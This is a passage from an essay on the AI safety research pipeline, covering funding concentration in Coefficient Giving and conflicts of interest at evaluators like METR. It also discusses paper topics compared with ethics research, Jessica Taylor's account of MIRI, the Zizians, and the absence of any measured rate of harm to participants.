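| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
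| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Any mention of harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Silva defined ethics as research on harm to people and safety as research on highly capable systems, which partly explains the last row. The trend is more informative. The share of safety papers that mentioned harm to people barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25, while the field grew more than thirtyfold.

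Silva's main concern is racism. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities, even though some studies had found that filters for toxic language treat speakers of African American English worse. These counts may partly reflect the method, because its definitions put most work on social bias, including those studies, under ethics, and an abstract can omit something that the paper discusses. Still, a filter that misjudges a whole dialect does not work properly, and one might expect a safety researcher to care about that.

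In the same data, only 28 of 2,182 papers were about scheming, dangerous abilities, biological risk or ways to control untrustworthy models. These are the dangers that the route's recruiters talk about most. Researchers probably publish that work elsewhere, and the conferences have probably adopted the word "safety" mostly for subjects that were easy to fit into ordinary machine learning. The field has clearly gained people and venues, but much less variety in what they study and how.

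### Dependence on one funder

A student can now join a university group, get advice from 80,000 Hours, take BlueDot's course, do a MATS fellowship and find a job at a nonprofit, with Coefficient Giving helping to fund every step. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, and a close-knit group of like-minded donors pays for programmes such as MATS and ARENA. By the estimates given earlier, no other funder is nearly as large.

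For a career, what matters is how many people can independently say yes. Suppose that an unusual but good project has a 30% chance of appealing to any one funder. With five funders who make up their own minds, the chance that at least one will pay is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

With a single funder, or five who copy one another, a project's chance of being funded is 30%. Independent funders would also fund more bad projects, so concentrated funding has some benefit. But a field that doesn't yet know how to solve its central problem has a lot to gain from unusual ideas.

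People may also keep their doubts to themselves if they expect to apply to the same funder throughout their careers. This is hard to measure because unspoken objections leave no record. Some critics do speak up. Transformer published an article criticising the network and disclosed in it that Coefficient is its main funder. AI Safety Camp has continued to support campaigns to stop AI development without the network's support and with a fraction of its former funding.

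The most serious problem is how these programmes are evaluated. The funder that ran the surveys of recruitment channels also funds many of those channels, and it has kept its assessments of MATS private. A programme that depends on the same funder has little reason to commission a study that might show the programme made no difference.

Personal ties extend to the groups that check the AI companies. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and METR has hired people from Coefficient and 80,000 Hours. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder used to work at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such conflicts in good faith. An outsider reading a METR report can't verify that and needs to at least know about the connections.

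Ahmed thinks the community is bad at disclosure. When she presented her research at Princeton, someone asked whether its members disclosed their funding, as scientists who take money from the tobacco industry are expected to. She told Hendrix that she had seen the opposite, including forum posts that advised leaving out or playing down a project's connection to effective altruism. Some professors who took money from the FTX fund regarded it as just another grant and didn't ask what its donors wanted to achieve. Adding a line that names the funder to every course and report would take almost no effort.

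Coefficient's staff have acknowledged some of these problems, including the bias in their own surveys. In 2025 the organisation published an appeal for other donors to support AI safety. Its staff have since said that the main limit on the field is a shortage of people to assess grants. Hiring more assessors would let Coefficient look at more proposals, but one organisation would still make the decisions.

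Defenders of this funding can fairly say that hardly anyone else offered it. Universities and government agencies showed little interest in alignment for years, and many of the programmes would not exist without this money. That is a good reason to be grateful for the funding, but it doesn't make the evaluations any more independent.

### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor, who helped Garrabrant with the work that became *Logical Induction*, was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In 2017 she had a psychotic episode and went into hospital. She described that period on LessWrong in October 2021, after a former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation with ties to the rationalists, published an account of psychological harm there.

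Taylor wrote that people around her believed human-level AI might arrive soon and that a small group might decide whether humanity survived. Researchers kept some of their work secret even from colleagues. She felt unable to talk openly about her fears, and thought these conditions had contributed to her breakdown. She also described other people in the same circles who had suffered psychotic episodes or killed themselves. She didn't think calling MIRI or CFAR a cult was useful for understanding what had gone wrong.

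The post drew a very long argument. Some readers thought the comparison with Leverage was unfair. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Taylor had left out the influence of a separate circle of friends, which he thought had more to do with her breakdown, and some of the other breakdowns, than MIRI or CFAR did. Taylor disputed this. Salamon made her comment about CFAR's role in MIRI's hiring in the same discussion.

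Parts of the account fit the public record, since MIRI later made secrecy the default for its new research and its leaders have always been open about how much they think is at stake. Outsiders cannot tell how much the secrecy or the perceived stakes contributed to one person's illness. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, when most people join these communities, and usually has several causes.

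### The Zizians

The most extreme case is a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, after the online name of its central figure. Some members had spent time among the Bay Area rationalists before turning against MIRI and CFAR. Investigators have connected people from the group with several killings since late 2022, including those of a landlord in California and a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. None of the murder charges had come to trial by the end of 2025, so claims about who was responsible and how far the group acted together were still allegations. The case shows that a few people on the edge of the community became dangerous, but it is poor evidence about what happens to someone who takes a course or a fellowship.

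### Causes, and what has changed

Members of the community have tried to work out why several of its offshoots went so badly wrong. Brennan interviewed people who had been involved for a 2025 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, and put much of the blame on isolation from outsiders and on the belief that the group's work might decide the fate of the world. Members who relied on the group for a job, a home and their friends found it hard to disagree and even harder to leave. Brennan advised people to keep their work, housing and friendships separate.

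The explanation is plausible because each condition makes the others worse. If the world is at stake, complaining about overwork seems selfish. If your landlord is also your manager, you can lose your home over a quarrel at work. If all your friends share the same beliefs, they are unlikely to tell you that something sounds wrong.

Ordinary unhappiness is probably much more common. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of interviews about life in the Bay Area, includes a young AI safety researcher, called Hamlet, who avoids asking stupid questions because the Berkeley community seems so elitist. Hamlet now endorses that description less strongly, but it resembles the account of the MATS respondent who came away feeling that they didn't belong in the field. The harm is practical as well as personal, because a researcher who is afraid to ask questions learns more slowly.

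Some of the conditions have changed. MIRI and CFAR no longer run residential workshops that double as job interviews, which participants found awkward even when nothing went wrong. Newcomers today are more likely to start with an online course, which they can take without leaving their home, job or friends. CEA's community health team takes complaints about behaviour at events and in local groups, but it already existed when Taylor wrote her account.

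A MATS fellow gets an income, housing, meals, colleagues and a reference from one programme. The free housing lets people without savings take part, but a fellow who falls out with a mentor has a lot to lose at once. The arrangement ends after about three months for those who don't continue, which makes it much safer than a shared house that nobody plans to leave. A programme could reduce the risk further by promising to provide housing and the stipend until the end of the term, whatever happens to the research.

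### No known rate of harm

Nobody knows how often this route into AI safety research harms people. The published cases became known because someone wrote about them or the police became involved, and there is no register of participants from which to calculate a rate.

A rough calculation shows why a list of cases isn't enough. Studies of general populations typically find somewhere around 30 new cases of psychotic illness per 100,000 people a year. If 5,000 people had been closely involved in these communities for ten years, one would expect

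5,000 × 10 × 30 ÷ 100,000 = 15

cases even if the communities did no harm at all. The expected number would be higher for a group made up mostly of young adults. For an institute with 20 staff over five years, the same rate gives 0.03, so a single case there would be much more surprising. But people look closely at that institute because a case occurred, and they don't look at the hundreds of small organisations where none did.

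The surveys described earlier can't fill the gap because they mostly missed people who had left. This includes the 2020 survey, in which rationalist institutions drew more negative answers than others. A useful study would survey everyone who started a programme in a given year, including those who left early, about their health and circumstances, once before the programme and again a year or two later. It would need a comparison group under similar pressure, such as doctoral students or applicants who just missed a place. Someone other than the programme or its funder would have to collect the answers, because people are unlikely to report harm to an organisation that may decide on their next grant.
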